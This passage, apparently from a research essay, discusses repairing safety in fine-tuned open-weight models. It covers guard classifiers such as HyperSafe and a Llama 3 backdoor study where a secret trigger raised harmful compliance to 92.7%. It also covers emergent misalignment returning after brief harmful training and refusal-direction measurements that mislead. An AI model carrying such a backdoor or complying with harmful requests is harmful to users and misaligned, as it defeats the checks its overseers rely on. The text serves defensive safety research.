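The developer of an open model no longer controls its weights after release, so someone who downloads the model can fine-tune it and never repair it. The cost of restoration is then infinite for the original developer, even if the person holding the weights could repair the model in two minutes. *TRACE* (2026) notes that repeating full alignment for every customised model would take too much computation, so repairs that need little computation matter. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) offers a patch for fine-tuned open models that needs no training, but whoever holds the weights still has to apply it. The original developer can act only before release, for example by training on more varied refusals so that safety declines more slowly.

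**Harm occurs before the repair.** The time of crisis measures how long a model is unsafe, but not how many people use it in that time. If a model receives 1,000 harmful requests a day and complies with 30%, it gives 900 harmful answers in three days, and repairing the model later does not undo their effects. The simplest solution is to keep the model out of use until the repair is complete.

If the model has to stay in service, a separate guard can protect users in the meantime. *HyperSafe* (2026) generates a small safety classifier from the internal activations of each fine-tuned model. The classifier redirects harmful requests to a refusal and leaves the model's weights unchanged. On held-out fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B, it reduced harmful responses from 19–31% to below 1% and kept average task accuracy within 1% of its previous level. Cao and colleagues' results suggest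 that a monitor reading the end of the request could also keep working after harmless fine-tuning, though less reliably on unfamiliar kinds of requests.

**No test detects the loss.** A developer who repairs a model only after it fails a test will not repair faults that the tests miss. Repairing on a fixed schedule can help, since the same repair may fix faults that the developer has not found. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 to comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger was present. Attack success was 12.4% without the trigger and 92.7% with it. The single-example repair reduced both rates to zero, although the example did not contain the trigger. However, a developer who did not know the trigger could not have confirmed that the repair had worked.

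A repaired model can also retain traces of the fault. Huang and colleagues found that harmless training quickly removed emergent misalignment, but a few steps of harmful training brought it back. They therefore advise against judging alignment by behaviour alone.

Internal measurements can also mislead. Researchers have linked refusal to a particular direction in a model's activations. On Mistral, distillation kept this direction closer to the original than supervised replay did, but supervised replay left the model far less likely to comply with harmful requests. A developer who measured safety by closeness to the original direction would have wrongly ranked distillation as the safer method. There is no agreed test for a model's goals, so a developer cannot know whether they need repair or whether a repair has worked.
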